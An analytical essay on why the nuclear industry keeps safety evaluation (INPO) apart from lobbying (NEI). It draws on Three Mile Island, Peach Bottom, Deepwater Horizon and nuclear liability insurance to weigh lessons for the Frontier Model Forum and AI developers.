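# The nuclear industry's separation of safety evaluation from lobbying, compared with the Frontier Model Forum

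## Two kinds of nuclear industry body after Three Mile Island

The companies that run America's nuclear power plants maintain two national bodies. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), in Atlanta, inspects and grades their plants but stays out of lobbying. That is the job of the Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), in Washington, which does no inspections. This arrangement is a natural comparison for the Frontier Model Forum (FMF), a non-profit that leading AI companies fund to work on safety and security. Outsiders often describe the FMF as mixing that work with policy engagement.

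The nuclear arrangement goes back to the accident at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. Early on 28 March 1979, the pumps feeding water to the steam generators stopped. The reactor shut down automatically, but a relief valve that had opened to let off pressure stuck open, and cooling water drained through it for more than two hours. Nothing in the control room showed the valve's position directly. The operators believed the system held too much water, so they cut back the emergency pumps that were replacing the lost water. Part of the core melted, though little radiation escaped. Much the same sequence had begun eighteen months earlier at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where the operators caught it in time, but nobody had passed the lesson on to Three Mile Island.

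President Carter appointed John Kemeny, a mathematician and the president of Dartmouth College, to lead an inquiry. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979), or Kemeny Commission, delivered its report on 30 October. The report harshly criticized both the plant's operating company, Metropolitan Edison, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses and inspects reactors. The company had trained its control-room operators to the NRC's standard, but the commissioners found that standard "shallow", according to Time's *Scathing Look at Nuclear Safety* (1979).

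If a company could follow the rules and still have operators who were unready for the accident, stricter rules would not be enough. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island asked for strict government standards but added that the industry "must also set and police its own standards of excellence". It wanted a programme of standards for management, quality assurance and operating procedures, backed by independent evaluations. It also wanted someone to collect and analyse operating experience from every plant and share it quickly, which had not happened after Davis-Besse. The Commission wanted each company to have a separate safety group that reported to senior management.

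The utilities had evidently started work on INPO before they read these recommendations, although people usually describe it as the industry's answer to them. In October the commissioners were already describing the "recently created" INPO as a possible vehicle for the programme, and the utilities formally founded it in December.

### How INPO evaluates a plant

The fullest outside description of INPO is in *Changing Business as Usual* (2011), by the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, which studied INPO as a possible model for the oil industry. It describes INPO's practice around 2010. INPO's own account, finished in August 2025, is a chapter of the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026).

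As of 2010, a full evaluation took about twenty people and five or six weeks. Roughly a third of the team were permanent INPO inspectors, a third were industry employees on loan for 18 to 24 months, and the rest were peers who joined for that one inspection and could not come from the utility being inspected. The team spent two weeks on data the plant had sent ahead, two weeks on site, a week writing, and perhaps another week reviewing the result with INPO's president.

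INPO still visits each plant about every two years, but since 2021 only every other visit has been a large review with 18 to 25 experts. The large review also serves as a peer review for the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), the international body that operators set up after Chernobyl. INPO runs WANO's Atlanta centre. The visits in between have a base team of four, and INPO sends more people to plants with worse records.

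On site, the inspectors review operations, maintenance, engineering, chemistry, radiation protection, training, fire protection and emergency preparedness. They also review issues that span departments, such as safety culture and how staff use lessons from past events. They watch control-room crews handle simulated emergencies and, when the timing allows, observe a refuelling outage or a startup. They judge the plant against "performance objectives and criteria" that INPO writes with industry help and that often go beyond federal requirements. INPO deliberately does not write its reports as checklists, because it does not want people to manage plants by ticking boxes.

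The team writes up the shortfalls it finds and rates the station overall from 1 (best) to 5. Some descriptions give the scale as 1 to 4, which is close to actual practice, because as of 2010 no site had received a 5 since the late 1980s. The utility's chief executive hears the results at an exit meeting, often with some less formal impressions of where problems might arise.

After that the report stays private. Members may not circulate it outside their own organisations or use it for competitive advantage, and INPO expects them to keep it out of litigation. Lessons of general interest go to the other members without the plant's name. This secrecy has two exceptions. The industry's mutual insurer receives copies, and the results affect members' premiums. And if INPO learns of a breach of federal rules that the utility has not reported, it undertakes to make sure the NRC is told.

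INPO justifies confidentiality by arguing that plant staff will not speak frankly to inspectors whose findings might end up in a newspaper or a courtroom. This is plausible, but confidentiality also prevents outsiders from checking whether a station rated 1 deserved that rating. As *Changing Business as Usual* notes, the Union of Concerned Scientists has at times accused INPO of inspecting some plants with too little rigour, and has asked whether an industry-funded body can be impartial.

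At INPO's annual conference, usually in November, its president takes the utility chief executives into a private room, without their staff, and shows them the grade of every site. Around 2010, about 40% of sites had a 1, another 40 to 50% had a 2, and 10 to 15% had a 3 or a 4. A chief executive with a 4 had to explain it to the others on the spot, and a 5 meant a shutdown. At the dinner afterwards, with everyone present, INPO congratulated only the sites with a 1. One chief executive said this got "the whole top level of the utility industry focused on the poor performer".

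INPO first helps a poorly performing plant with more visits, a recovery plan and experts on loan from better plants. If the plant's managers do not respond, INPO's chief executive goes to the company's chief executive, then if necessary to its board. As a last resort, INPO can suspend the company's membership. Peach Bottom, a Pennsylvania plant belonging to Philadelphia Electric, was the case that made INPO's reputation. From December 1984, INPO's inspectors reported pervasive safety problems there, including employees asleep on the job. They came back, wrote letters and met the management, but were not satisfied with the response. The NRC then ordered the plant to shut. When the company submitted a restart plan, a panel convened by INPO condemned it so sharply that several top executives lost their jobs in 1988. INPO could therefore help to remove a utility's leadership, but in this case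 that took more than three years and an order from the regulator.

Since 2014, INPO staff have continuously reviewed operating data from every station between visits, looking for early signs of decline. They sort the stations by how much attention each one needs. A station in the "monitoring" category gets only routine contact. One in "augmented monitoring" gets a detailed improvement plan, and one in "full monitoring" gets a recovery plan with help from INPO and the industry. INPO can also single out a station in full monitoring for "special focus".

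Jeff Place, INPO's executive vice president for industry strategy, told Gallier (2026) in *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* that just under 70% of stations were in the lowest category in January 2026, and that INPO wants 90% there by 2030. The figure seems to include the foreign plants that INPO looks after for WANO as well as the American ones.

I would be easy to over-read that target.

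INPO does the sorting itself, and it redesigned the system from 2020 partly to lighten the burden on good performers, after feedback from the industry. A rise to 90% could therefore reflect either better plants or more lenient inspection. Place's other measure, the number of "consequential events", is somewhat harder to skew. INPO regards these events as precursors of more serious ones and aims to halve them over a ten-year strategy. Place says the industry has beaten the target every year.

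World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture* (2010) reports that James Ellis, then INPO's president, compared the industry of the 1980s with that of 2010 in his evidence to the oil spill inquiry. A typical reactor's annual output had risen from about 63% of its maximum to about 91%. Automatic shutdowns at the average reactor had fallen from about seven a year to none, and workers' routine radiation exposure had fallen to a sixth of its earlier level. Plants improved while INPO was inspecting them, but this doesn't prove that INPO caused the improvement.

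### Who lobbied before NEI, and what NEI asks for now

In 1979, before NEI existed, the industry's main representative was the Atomic Industrial Forum, a trade association founded in 1953. In 1987 the industry reorganised the Forum's work, giving regulatory and technical questions with the NRC to the Nuclear Management and Resources Council and public communications to the US Council for Energy Awareness. Another body, the American Nuclear Energy Council, dealt with Congress. In 1994 these three merged with the nuclear division of the Edison Electric Institute, the electric utilities' general association, to form NEI.

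After Three Mile Island, the utilities added a safety body, INPO, to an industry that already had lobbyists. Fifteen years later, they merged the industry's policy bodies but left INPO out. The utilities therefore didn't plan the two kinds of body together.

The clearest example of the Nuclear Energy Institute's current work is *Accelerating NRC Reform*, a long list of proposals it made to the regulator in July 2025. Congress had passed the ADVANCE Act in 2024 to speed up nuclear licensing, and President Trump had ordered a reform of the NRC in May 2025. NEI asked for firm licensing deadlines of 18 months for the first reactor of a kind and 12 months for later ones. It asked the NRC to cut back routine inspections, close its regional offices and let plant operators take over the mock attacks that the NRC runs to test their security. It also wanted to abolish many reporting duties, including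 the rules that require operators to notify the NRC of events at their plants. NEI argued that such reports take up operators' time and that the NRC's resident inspectors already know what is happening.

NEI says the package would not lower the standards that protect the public, and that less paperwork would let the regulator concentrate on real risks. Some of the proposals may well help it do so. But NEI is plainly advocating on behalf of companies that would save money under the proposals, about how closely the government should watch those companies.

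A proposal on radiation doses illustrates the division of labour between NEI and INPO. American rules require operators to keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA), not merely below the legal limit. NEI wants to replace this requirement with guidance that would apply to workers only above 2 rem a year; the legal limit is 5 rem. INPO has tracked radiation exposure at plants for decades and presumably has views on the requirement. But when Gallier asked about ALARA, Place answered that "we're not involved in policymaking" and that INPO would help the industry meet whatever standard emerged.

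### Members, money and tax status

At an NRC conference in March 2026, the agency's chairman, Ho Nieh, said that NEI and INPO have "basically the same members". In the transcript, the NRC's *Shaping a Resilient and Innovative Future for Nuclear Safety* (2026), NEI's president, Maria Korsnick, also says that NEI has more than 370 member organisations in 17 countries, from uranium miners to reactor developers and technology companies. INPO has 22 members, including every organisation licensed to operate or build a commercial nuclear plant in the United States. Nieh's remark is true of the companies that run reactors, but most of NEI's members don't run any.

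Both INPO and NEI get most of their money from members' dues. INPO's budget is about $110 million, and each member's share depends on how many sites and reactors it has. INPO's board is made up of utility executives, and it has an advisory council of 10 to 15 people from outside the industry. NEI's board includes people from suppliers and other companies as well as utilities. The industry runs both bodies, so INPO is independent only in the limited sense that it has a single job and no obligations to companies that sell reactors and fuel.

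INPO and NEI also differ in tax status. INPO is a 501(c)(3) organisation, the category for charities and for educational and scientific bodies, which may lobby only as an insubstantial part of what they do. NEI is a 501(c)(6) business association and may lobby without limit, although its members cannot deduct the share of their dues that pays for lobbying. According to its chapter in the NRC report, INPO abstains from "public, media, or legislative activities to promote nuclear power" because they could make it look less objective and could endanger its not-for-profit status. This policy is stricter than INPO's tax status requires.

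INPO's separation from lobbying still allows it to communicate with government. Its staff sit on industry working groups that deal with the NRC on regulatory questions, and it gives the NRC some of the operating data that the agency uses in its oversight. At the March 2026 conference, Korsnick cited INPO's and NEI's work on the industry's improving performance to argue that the regulator could look at less. INPO's president, Robert Willard, said on the same stage that the NRC "is moving in exactly the correct direction now".

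## The case for keeping safety evaluation apart from lobbying

INPO says it avoids promotional work because that work might make it look less objective. A stronger argument is that lobbying would make a safety body worse at its job, whatever outsiders thought of it. The commission on the Deepwater Horizon spill came closest to making this argument in full. The blowout, in April 2010, killed eleven people and released more than four million barrels of oil into the Gulf of Mexico. The commission concluded that American standards for offshore drilling were so weak partly because the American Petroleum Institute (API), which wrote many of them, was also the oil industry's main lobbyist.

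The commissioners argued that it is hard for one organisation to both find an industry's faults and speak up for it. They also argued that a lobby needs positions all its members can accept, and that such positions tend to make poor safety standards. The case for separation also rests on a third claim, which is mostly inference, that companies admit more to a body that has no political use for their admissions.

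### Finding fault and defending the industry

Safety evaluators look for problems that a plant's managers have missed or hidden, which can conflict with lobbyists' work of persuading legislators and regulators to think well of the industry. If one organisation does both, a harsh finding makes trouble for colleagues who may have to defend the industry in Congress. Inspectors then have an easier life if they write gentler reports, so evaluations can suffer even if nobody suppresses a finding.

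API's record supports a slightly different version of this argument, because API wrote standards rather than grading companies. The Interior Department often adopted those standards as federal regulations. Yet the commissioners write in *Changing Business as Usual* that API regularly resisted new safety rules that would raise costs. For years it fought a proposal to require every offshore operator to run a complete safety management system. Britain had adopted a similar approach after the Piper Alpha platform disaster of 1988, but the United States imposed the requirement only after the 2010 spill. API also opposed changes to incident reporting that would have helped identify risks.

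Because API both wrote safety standards and lobbied against regulation, the government was taking its safety rules from an organisation that wanted fewer of them. API would presumably have fought the same rules even if somebody else had written the standards. When the Deepwater Horizon crew were closing off their well, no meaningful federal rule covered how to cement it or test the cement, and no rule covered the pressure test that shows whether oil and gas are leaking in. The commissioners blamed API's standards for such gaps, although the regulator could have written better rules itself.

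A combined nuclear body would face a similar conflict. Pierobon's *Two utilities withdraw from leading nuclear energy trade group* quotes Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, a critic of the industry, on NEI's campaign to cut plants' operating costs by 30%. Lyman says NEI pursued this by lobbying the NRC to change its inspections and enforcement. If INPO had been part of NEI, it would have been looking for safety problems while its colleagues argued that the government could scrutinize plants less.

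### What companies will admit

INPO argues that plant staff would be less frank if their words could reach a newspaper or a courtroom. The same reasoning applies to politics. Suppose a maintenance manager tells visiting inspectors that crews have been skipping a check. If the inspectors' employer is also preparing testimony in favour of lighter regulation, the admission embarrasses that employer, and the manager's superiors know it. A company that disagrees with the rest of the industry about policy also has to worry that its opponents may help run the body that holds its safety record.

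This is plausible, but it's the weakest of the three claims, because separation is not the only way to keep plant reports from lobbyists. A combined organisation could forbid its inspectors to share them, much as a law firm keeps one client's papers from the lawyers acting for another. Companies would have to trust that rule, though, and would find it easier to trust a separate body.

Michael Bromwich, who ran the federal offshore regulator after the Deepwater Horizon spill, warned that oil companies might not want an INPO-like body to inspect their rigs because the inspections could reveal proprietary technology to competitors. Keeping lobbyists out of that body would not address this concern.

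### The lowest common denominator

A lobby has more influence if it can claim to speak for the whole industry, so it has reason to keep its weakest members happy. One industry representative told the commissioners that API's standards increasingly reflected the "lowest common denominator", a level that almost every operator could easily reach, rather than the industry's best practice. The commissioners concluded that API, as a consensus-based organisation, was "culturally ill-suited to drive a safety revolution".

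INPO's annual reading of the grades would be very awkward for a lobbying group. It's hard to imagine a trade association confronting its worst performers and then asking all its members to sign a joint letter to Congress later the same day.

The evidence for this claim is suggestive. From 2004 to 2009, the offshore death rate per hour worked was more than four times as high in American waters as in European ones, although many of the same companies operated in both. The commissioners attributed this to differences in culture and regulation rather than to the work itself. Weak standards may well have contributed, but American and European regulators also differed in other ways. The remark about the lowest common denominator came from an unnamed insider, whose company may have had its own reasons for wanting stricter standards.

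Consensus is also a problem for bodies that do no lobbying. INPO depends on its members' dues, so if a utility could leave whenever it disliked a grade, INPO would have to please its weakest members. Separating evaluation from lobbying removes one source of pressure towards low standards, but something else has to keep poor performers from leaving.

### What the oil industry built instead

In its January 2011 recommendations, the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling asked the oil companies to create a safety institute of their own. The institute would audit its members, compare their records at annual meetings and give awards to the best. It would have to be separate from API "or any other advocacy or trade association". The commissioners also wanted an independent party to audit the institute after five years. If that audit found that safety had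 improved, the government might make participation compulsory for any company that wanted to drill.

The commissioners did not offer this as a substitute for regulation. Claims Journal had reported in August 2010 that William Reilly, the commission's co-chairman, wanted any new body to supplement strong federal oversight.

API objected at once. In *Presidential Commission Fails to Recognize Safety Improvements* (Van Ryan, 2011), Erik Milito, an API director, accused the commission of "casting doubt on an entire industry" because of one incident. Safety+Health's *Government, industry unprepared for risks* reported that API was already developing its own safety programme for deepwater drilling. The campaign group Oil Change International complained that API was about to take on the role for which the commission had found it unfit.

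API went ahead and launched the Center for Offshore Safety in 2011. The centre works on safety management and audits, as the commissioners had wanted, but it is part of API, not the separate organisation they had asked for. API grouped it with its standards and certification work, away from its lobbyists.

API's own staff continued to combine the two kinds of work. In *Innovations in Safety Since the 2010 Macondo Incident*, Hopkins (2015), a senior policy adviser at API, told a congressional committee that the job included both "advocating for and advancing offshore safety" and developing API's safety standards. None of this shows that the centre does its work badly, and blowouts on the scale of Deepwater Horizon are too rare for its record to show whether it does.

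### Two utilities leave the lobby

A dispute in the nuclear industry shows the benefit of separation more clearly. Entergy and NextEra Energy, which together ran 18 reactors, nearly a fifth of the American total, let their NEI memberships lapse. Bloomberg Law's *Entergy, NextEra Go It Alone After Nuclear Power Trade Group Exit* (2018) dates this to 1 February 2018 and reports that Entergy planned to advocate for nuclear power in other ways.

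NextEra soon explained itself in a lawsuit, which Greentech Media described. NEI had backed a proposal by the energy secretary, Rick Perry, to subsidise struggling coal and nuclear plants. NextEra also owned gas, wind and solar plants, which would have had to compete with the subsidised ones. It accused NEI of promoting "irrational and unreasonable policies" and of paying for studies that exaggerated the risks to the electricity grid. Korsnick, NEI's president, replied that NEI had consulted its members and acted on what they said. So a lobby does not always wait for all its members to agree, and in this case NextEra left over a position it would not accept.

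Both companies almost certainly stayed in INPO, though coverage of their departure did not address this. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) reports that every American utility with a nuclear plant is now a member. Leaving would also have been difficult. The industry's mutual insurer required plant owners to belong to INPO or show equivalent oversight, and as of 2010 no owner had tried to do without INPO.

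If NEI had also been the industry's safety inspector, NextEra would have had to choose between paying for a campaign against its own interests and giving up its peer evaluations. Because the two roles were separate, the dispute about subsidies did not have to interrupt inspections of NextEra's eight reactors.

The dispute did disrupt one safety service, which NEI ran. Nuclear operators share a database of workers' authorisation records, which they use to screen the many temporary staff they bring in for refuelling shutdowns. When NextEra left, NEI cut off its access, days before a planned shutdown at NextEra's St. Lucie plant in Florida. According to NextEra, NEI then offered access until the end of March for $860,000, mostly for membership fees unrelated to the database. A NextEra spokesman called this "the very definition of extortion". Korsnick denied any retaliation and said NEI was still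 supplying the information NextEra needed to comply with NRC rules.

NEI won in September 2018, when a federal judge in Florida ruled that its contract allowed it to cut NextEra off, according to Law360's *Florida Power & Light Company et al v. Nuclear Energy Institute, Inc* (2018). If anything, the ruling helps the case for separation, because it suggests that a lobby that owns a safety service may be entitled to withdraw it from a company that leaves over policy. Entergy, at least, later reconciled with NEI, whose board members elected Entergy's chief executive, Drew Marsh, as their chair in 2025, according to the Nuclear Energy Institute's *NEI Announces New Board and Executive Committee Leadership*.

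### What AI governance writers take from INPO

Researchers who study AI governance often cite the nuclear industry, but none seems to have contrasted INPO with NEI. The closest work is *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* (Simpson, Ortega and Trager, 2025), which draws four lessons from aviation and four from nuclear power. It uses them to make five recommendations for industry bodies, including the FMF, and two for national regulators. Its main argument is that voluntary safety bodies can apply AI companies' expertise and resources to emerging risks without overburdening the companies, and it presents this as a reason to scrutinise such bodies more closely as they become more important. Its abstract does not mention lobbying.

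Others look to different parts of the nuclear system. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of this literature, describes several proposals for domestic safety regulation: making developers prove that their systems are safe enough, copying nuclear liability and insurance rules, and investigating AI accidents and near misses. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) singles out INPO as an unusually effective case of self-regulation, but emphasises its links to the industry's insurer and the threat of tighter government rules. Applying the argument about lobbying to the FMF therefore means building it directly from the nuclear and oil cases.

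### Influence without lobbying

INPO has affected public policy a good deal without lobbying. The clearest case is the training of plant staff, which INPO reviews and accredits. In 1982 Congress told the NRC to issue regulations or other guidance on training at nuclear plants. The NRC issued a policy statement in 1985 instead of a binding rule. The statement endorsed INPO's accreditation programme and left the industry to carry it out.

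Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, sued, and in *Public Citizen v. NRC* (1990) a federal appeals court held that Congress had wanted mandatory requirements, which a policy statement did not provide. The NRC adopted a binding training rule in 1993, but it still relies heavily on INPO's accreditation to show that plants comply. Scott Morris, a former NRC official, told Camacho that the agency had "delegated some of its regulatory authority, so to speak, to INPO".

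For several years, then, INPO's programme gave the regulator a reason not to regulate, a result that a lobbyist would have welcomed. The NRC may have been right on the merits, because the Three Mile Island commission had found the agency's own standard for operator training shallow, and INPO probably knew more about the subject. The decision was also the NRC's to make, and a court was able to correct it. These are fair points, but they also mean that knowing a safety body doesn't lobby is little help in judging how much it affects regulation.

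The same thing may be happening with inspections. Nieh, the NRC's chairman, has defended plans for fewer plant inspections by pointing to the industry's strong safety culture, and he told Camacho that INPO's process is "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". That may be true of the existing plants, but new companies don't have to join INPO. Nine companies are taking part in an Energy Department programme to build advanced reactors quickly, and as of April 2026 only one, Natura Resources, had joined INPO's programme for reactor suppliers. Another, Aalo Atomics, said it was too early to commit before it knew how the NRC would oversee small reactors. INPO is talking to more of the newcomers and expects its contact with them to grow, but its thoroughness is no reason for the NRC to inspect them less before they join.

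Separation may also help the lobbyists. In 2010, when oil investigators were considering INPO as a model, NEI's then president, Marvin Fertel, praised INPO's work to reporters, and Claims Journal described NEI as "unrelated" to INPO. Praise from a separate organisation sounds more convincing than an industry body's praise for its own inspections. Korsnick similarly used INPO's work in 2026 when arguing for lighter oversight. There's nothing wrong with this if the plants really are as good as INPO thinks, because good evidence ought to influence regulators whoever presents it.

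### The problem of secrecy

Outsiders can't easily tell whether the plants are that good, because INPO does not publish its grades or reports. In 1992 the appeals court that had decided the training case ruled that the NRC could also withhold from the public safety reports that INPO had given it voluntarily. NEI can therefore cite the industry's overall improvement without critics being able to examine the individual evaluations behind it.

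A separate safety body could publish its findings, so separation doesn't cause this secrecy. A combined body would have more reason to hide its findings. Defenders of INPO can also point out that its reports were never meant to inform the public. The NRC does its own inspections and publishes the results. As of 2010, INPO met the agency four times a year and told it about serious problems at particular plants.

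An outside audit, as the oil spill commission proposed, could check a safety body without making each plant's results public. The auditor could read the confidential reports, compare the grades with what later happened at the plants, and publish a judgement on the evaluator alone. People living near a reactor would still not learn its grade, but they would learn whether the grades are reliable.

The defence that relies on the NRC depends on the quality of the NRC's own public record. NEI's 2025 proposals would shrink that record by reducing routine inspections and ending many of the reports that operators must send the agency. If the NRC accepts the proposals, the public will have to take more of INPO's judgements on trust.

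## The case that liability and regulation made INPO work

A rival explanation of INPO's success is that utilities stayed in INPO and obeyed it because they would have to pay for one another's accidents and because the NRC could shut down their plants. If so, INPO might have worked nearly as well inside a trade association.

The blogger Devanney makes the liability argument most strongly, saying that the law on nuclear accidents "created a suicide pact" among the plants. But Devanney also thinks the plants would run just as well if their regulator, the NRC, disappeared. The effects of shared liability and regulation should therefore be tested separately.

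### Paying for a stranger's accident

Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957 to limit what nuclear companies could owe the public after an accident and to make sure victims could collect what they were owed. Each site carries $500 million of private liability insurance. If an accident causes more damage than that, the owners of all large reactors share the excess equally for each reactor they own. Their payments are called retrospective premiums because they fall due only after the accident. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) puts the limit on these premiums at $158.0 million per reactor for each accident, with 95 reactors in the pool. A 5% surcharge can raise this to $165.9 million.

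Suppose a company owns five reactors, and an accident at another company's plant does $2.4 billion of damage. That plant's insurance pays the first $500 million. The remaining $1.9 billion is divided among 95 reactors at $20 million each, so the company owes $100 million. If the damage reaches about $15.5 billion, the company owes the maximum of $158.0 million per reactor, or $790 million. The surcharge would raise that to about $830 million. Owners pay at most $24.7 million per reactor in any year, so the company would pay up to $123.5 million a year for more than six years.

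This gives utilities a good reason to care how other companies run their plants. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the first detailed study of the industry's reform, Rees quotes Walter McCarthy, a utility chief executive, telling other chief executives that "each licensee is a hostage of every other licensee".

But the Act can't be the whole explanation. The utilities already shared liability before Three Mile Island, when, by Rees's account, each operated in isolation. No company has ever had to pay a retrospective premium. Claims and legal costs from Three Mile Island came to about $71 million, well within the first layer of insurance. The Act also caps what the industry can owe. Damage to the public from the 2011 Fukushima disaster exceeded $90 billion, and the Congressional Research Service calculates that liability for a similar three-reactor accident in the United States would be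 capped at $47.8 billion.

The utilities probably feared the public's reaction more than the insurance premiums. According to *Creation of Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO)* (Wallace, 2011), a set of slides by a former nuclear executive, companies cancelled 100 planned plants after Three Mile Island. They would have cancelled some of those plants anyway, because the industry had overbuilt. But a country that loses patience with nuclear power can do without it, because electricity has other sources.

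### Insurance that depends on INPO

Utilities also need insurance for their own sites, and this gives INPO more direct leverage. After Three Mile Island, the NRC began requiring plant owners to insure against the cost of stabilising and cleaning up a damaged reactor. The minimum cover is now $1.06 billion per site. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, the only insurer that provides it is Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual company owned by the utilities and unconnected to NEI.

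The utilities' mutual insurer expects its customers to belong to INPO, so a utility can legally leave INPO but is hardly free to do so in practice. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling expected that if a utility did leave, the insurer's board would quickly discuss withdrawing that utility's cover.

As of 2010, the mutual insurer charged lower premiums to sites with INPO's best grades. Members also have a stake in one another's grades, because the insurer can demand ten times a member's annual premium to cover losses, according to AM Best, an agency that rates insurers. A badly run plant can therefore cost other utilities money even if no radiation leaves the site.

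### Who changed Peach Bottom

Rees uses the Peach Bottom plant to show how much power INPO had. *A Comparison of Government Regulation of Risk* (Taylor and Wolak, 2012) follows Rees in crediting INPO's industry panel with removing Philadelphia Electric's top managers, but omits the NRC's order to shut the plant. The oil spill commission mentioned the order but said INPO's concerns had prompted it.

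A letter from the time suggests otherwise. INPO's president, Zack Pate, wrote it on 11 January 1988 to the directors of the company that ran Peach Bottom, and the company's president, Austin (1988), forwarded it to the NRC. Pate recounts that INPO gave the plant a 5, the lowest grade, after an inspection in December 1985. By 2010 a 5 meant a shutdown, but in 1986 Peach Bottom kept running, and that November INPO raised its grade to a 4.

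The NRC's warnings had been no more effective. The agency fined the company in June 1986 and criticised its managers' "defensive attitude", and in November the agency's chairman met the chief executive privately. Then six General Electric engineers, whom the company had hired to make its operators more professional, reported the operators' conduct to the NRC, having already told the company's managers without result. On 31 March 1987 the NRC ordered both reactors shut down because it no longer had "reasonable assurance" that the company would run them safely. *Proposed Enforcement Actions Against Philadelphia Electric Company* (Stello, 1988), an NRC staff paper, says the agency's investigators validated the information it had received before it issued the order.

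The order stopped the reactors, which INPO's worst grade had not done, and made every month of delay expensive. Press estimates cited in a chronology by the campaign group Three Mile Island Alert put the total cost between $250 million and $300 million. The company removed the plant manager and the shift superintendents. It also asked INPO to form the industry panel, so the panel existed only because the NRC had closed the plant.

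Nine months later, though, the order had not changed the company's leadership. Pate wrote that the company had made its operators "the scapegoats" and appeared to have held nobody at headquarters accountable. He had told the directors in August 1987 that their recovery plan might well satisfy the NRC but that the improvements were unlikely to last. Austin resigned about three weeks after the January letter, and the chief executive, James Everett, retired in April.

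INPO probably deserves most of the credit for those departures. The NRC had also refused to accept that the trouble was confined to the plant, but Pate was asking for more than he expected the NRC to demand. He asked the company to send his letter to the mutual insurer, the plant's co-owners and the NRC's chairman, all of whom could make the company's position worse. Similar criticism from INPO while the reactors were running had led to improvement programmes and a reorganisation, but no lasting change.

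INPO's effect is harder to separate from the NRC's in evidence from the whole industry. Taylor and Wolak cite a 1996 study that found that the risk of unplanned outages fell after Three Mile Island, and fell most at the plants where it had been highest. One would expect this if INPO's pressure on poor performers worked. But the NRC changed its oversight in the same period, and utilities later gained financial reasons to keep their plants running. Peach Bottom is better evidence, though it's only one case. It suggests that INPO needed the NRC, but it doesn't suggest that INPO could have done as well with lobbyists on its staff.

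### Which start-ups join

The new reactor companies of 2026 provide a rough test of the rival explanation, because INPO's policy on lobbying was the same for all of them but their exposure to liability and to the NRC differed. Camacho reported that, as of April, most of the nine companies in the Energy Department's pilot programme had not committed to INPO. TerraPower became the first advanced reactor company to join as an operating member on 21 July, according to its *CEO Statement* (2026).

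Price-Anderson's shared premiums apply only to reactors of 100 megawatts or more, so the owner of a microreactor would owe nothing for an accident at another company's plant. Under the NRC's rules, a reactor under 100 megawatts needs at most $74 million of liability insurance, and the government pays for further damage up to a total of $560 million.

The pilot companies could also start their reactors without the NRC's usual review. TRTR's *Meet the Fleet of Zero-Power Reactors* (2026), a newsletter for operators of research reactors, reports that four microreactors under the Energy Department's authority achieved a self-sustaining chain reaction by the programme's 4 July deadline. The NRC's rule on clean-up insurance applies to its licence holders, so it presumably doesn't push the operators of these reactors towards the mutual insurer and INPO.

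TerraPower's plant in Wyoming, by contrast, will produce 345 megawatts, enough to bring it into the shared premiums once it is running. Nuclear News' *TerraPower becomes first advanced reactor company to join INPO* (2026) reports that the NRC approved the plant's construction permit in March and that the company plans to apply for an operating licence by March 2028.

All this fits the rival explanation well, but TerraPower also differs from the others because it has a commercial plant under construction. Many start-ups have only designs and may not yet see a need for an operators' organisation. There are also exceptions. Oklo, one of the pilot companies, hopes to join INPO's supplier programme, and NuScale already belongs to it, although its 77-megawatt reactors would be exempt from the shared premiums. Still, INPO's abstention from lobbying was evidently not enough to get the pilot companies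 to join.

The owner of a microreactor might not be inspected by INPO or have to share in other owners' losses. The established utilities have more to lose from this than the newcomers do because, as INPO's Jeff Place has warned, an accident at a microreactor could turn the public against every nuclear plant.

### How AI developers compare

No law makes one AI developer pay for another's disaster. AI developers do share a reputation, and Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, argues that an AI equivalent of Three Mile Island would hurt them all. But each would prefer that the others pay to prevent it, and a company that a catastrophe would bankrupt has less reason to worry about the full cost. Taylor and Wolak argue that banks have less reason to police one another than nuclear utilities do, because the economy cannot do without banks. If governments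 come to see AI in the same way, AI developers will have less to fear from one another's failures.

Insurance is also weak. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI risks, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic cannot buy enough cover. The largest technology companies, such as Google and Microsoft, can insure themselves through subsidiaries, but a subsidiary is hardly an independent check on its parent. Trout wants AI developers to form a mutual insurer like the nuclear industry's. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout 2024) had already proposed strict liability for AI catastrophes, with compulsory insurance.

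Trout cites nuclear insurers' estimate in the 1970s of about one serious incident in 400 reactor-years, which proved roughly right, while a government report had put the figure at one in 20,000. AI risk may be harder to price, because the technology changes so fast that past losses are little help in predicting future ones. Trout accepts this, but thinks insurers could keep up by continually testing AI systems. The nuclear mutual can also use INPO's grades, whereas an AI mutual would first have to find or build an inspectorate.

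AI developers also compete much harder than the utilities did. For much of INPO's history, regulators limited the price of nuclear electricity, so a utility had little to gain by taking risks and little to lose by helping another. Taylor and Wolak warned in 2012 that electricity markets were weakening this protection. In Texas the price had reached $3,000 per megawatt-hour in the summer of 2011, when a nuclear plant cost about $15 per megawatt-hour to operate, so an owner could be tempted to postpone a shutdown needed for safety. AI developers face a similar temptation whenever a rival is about to release a better model.

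Competition law makes cooperation riskier still. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argued that fear of antitrust action could deter AI companies from useful safety work, including agreements to pause development when a model crosses a danger threshold. In September 2026 chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had in effect made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting an AI slowdown (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026).

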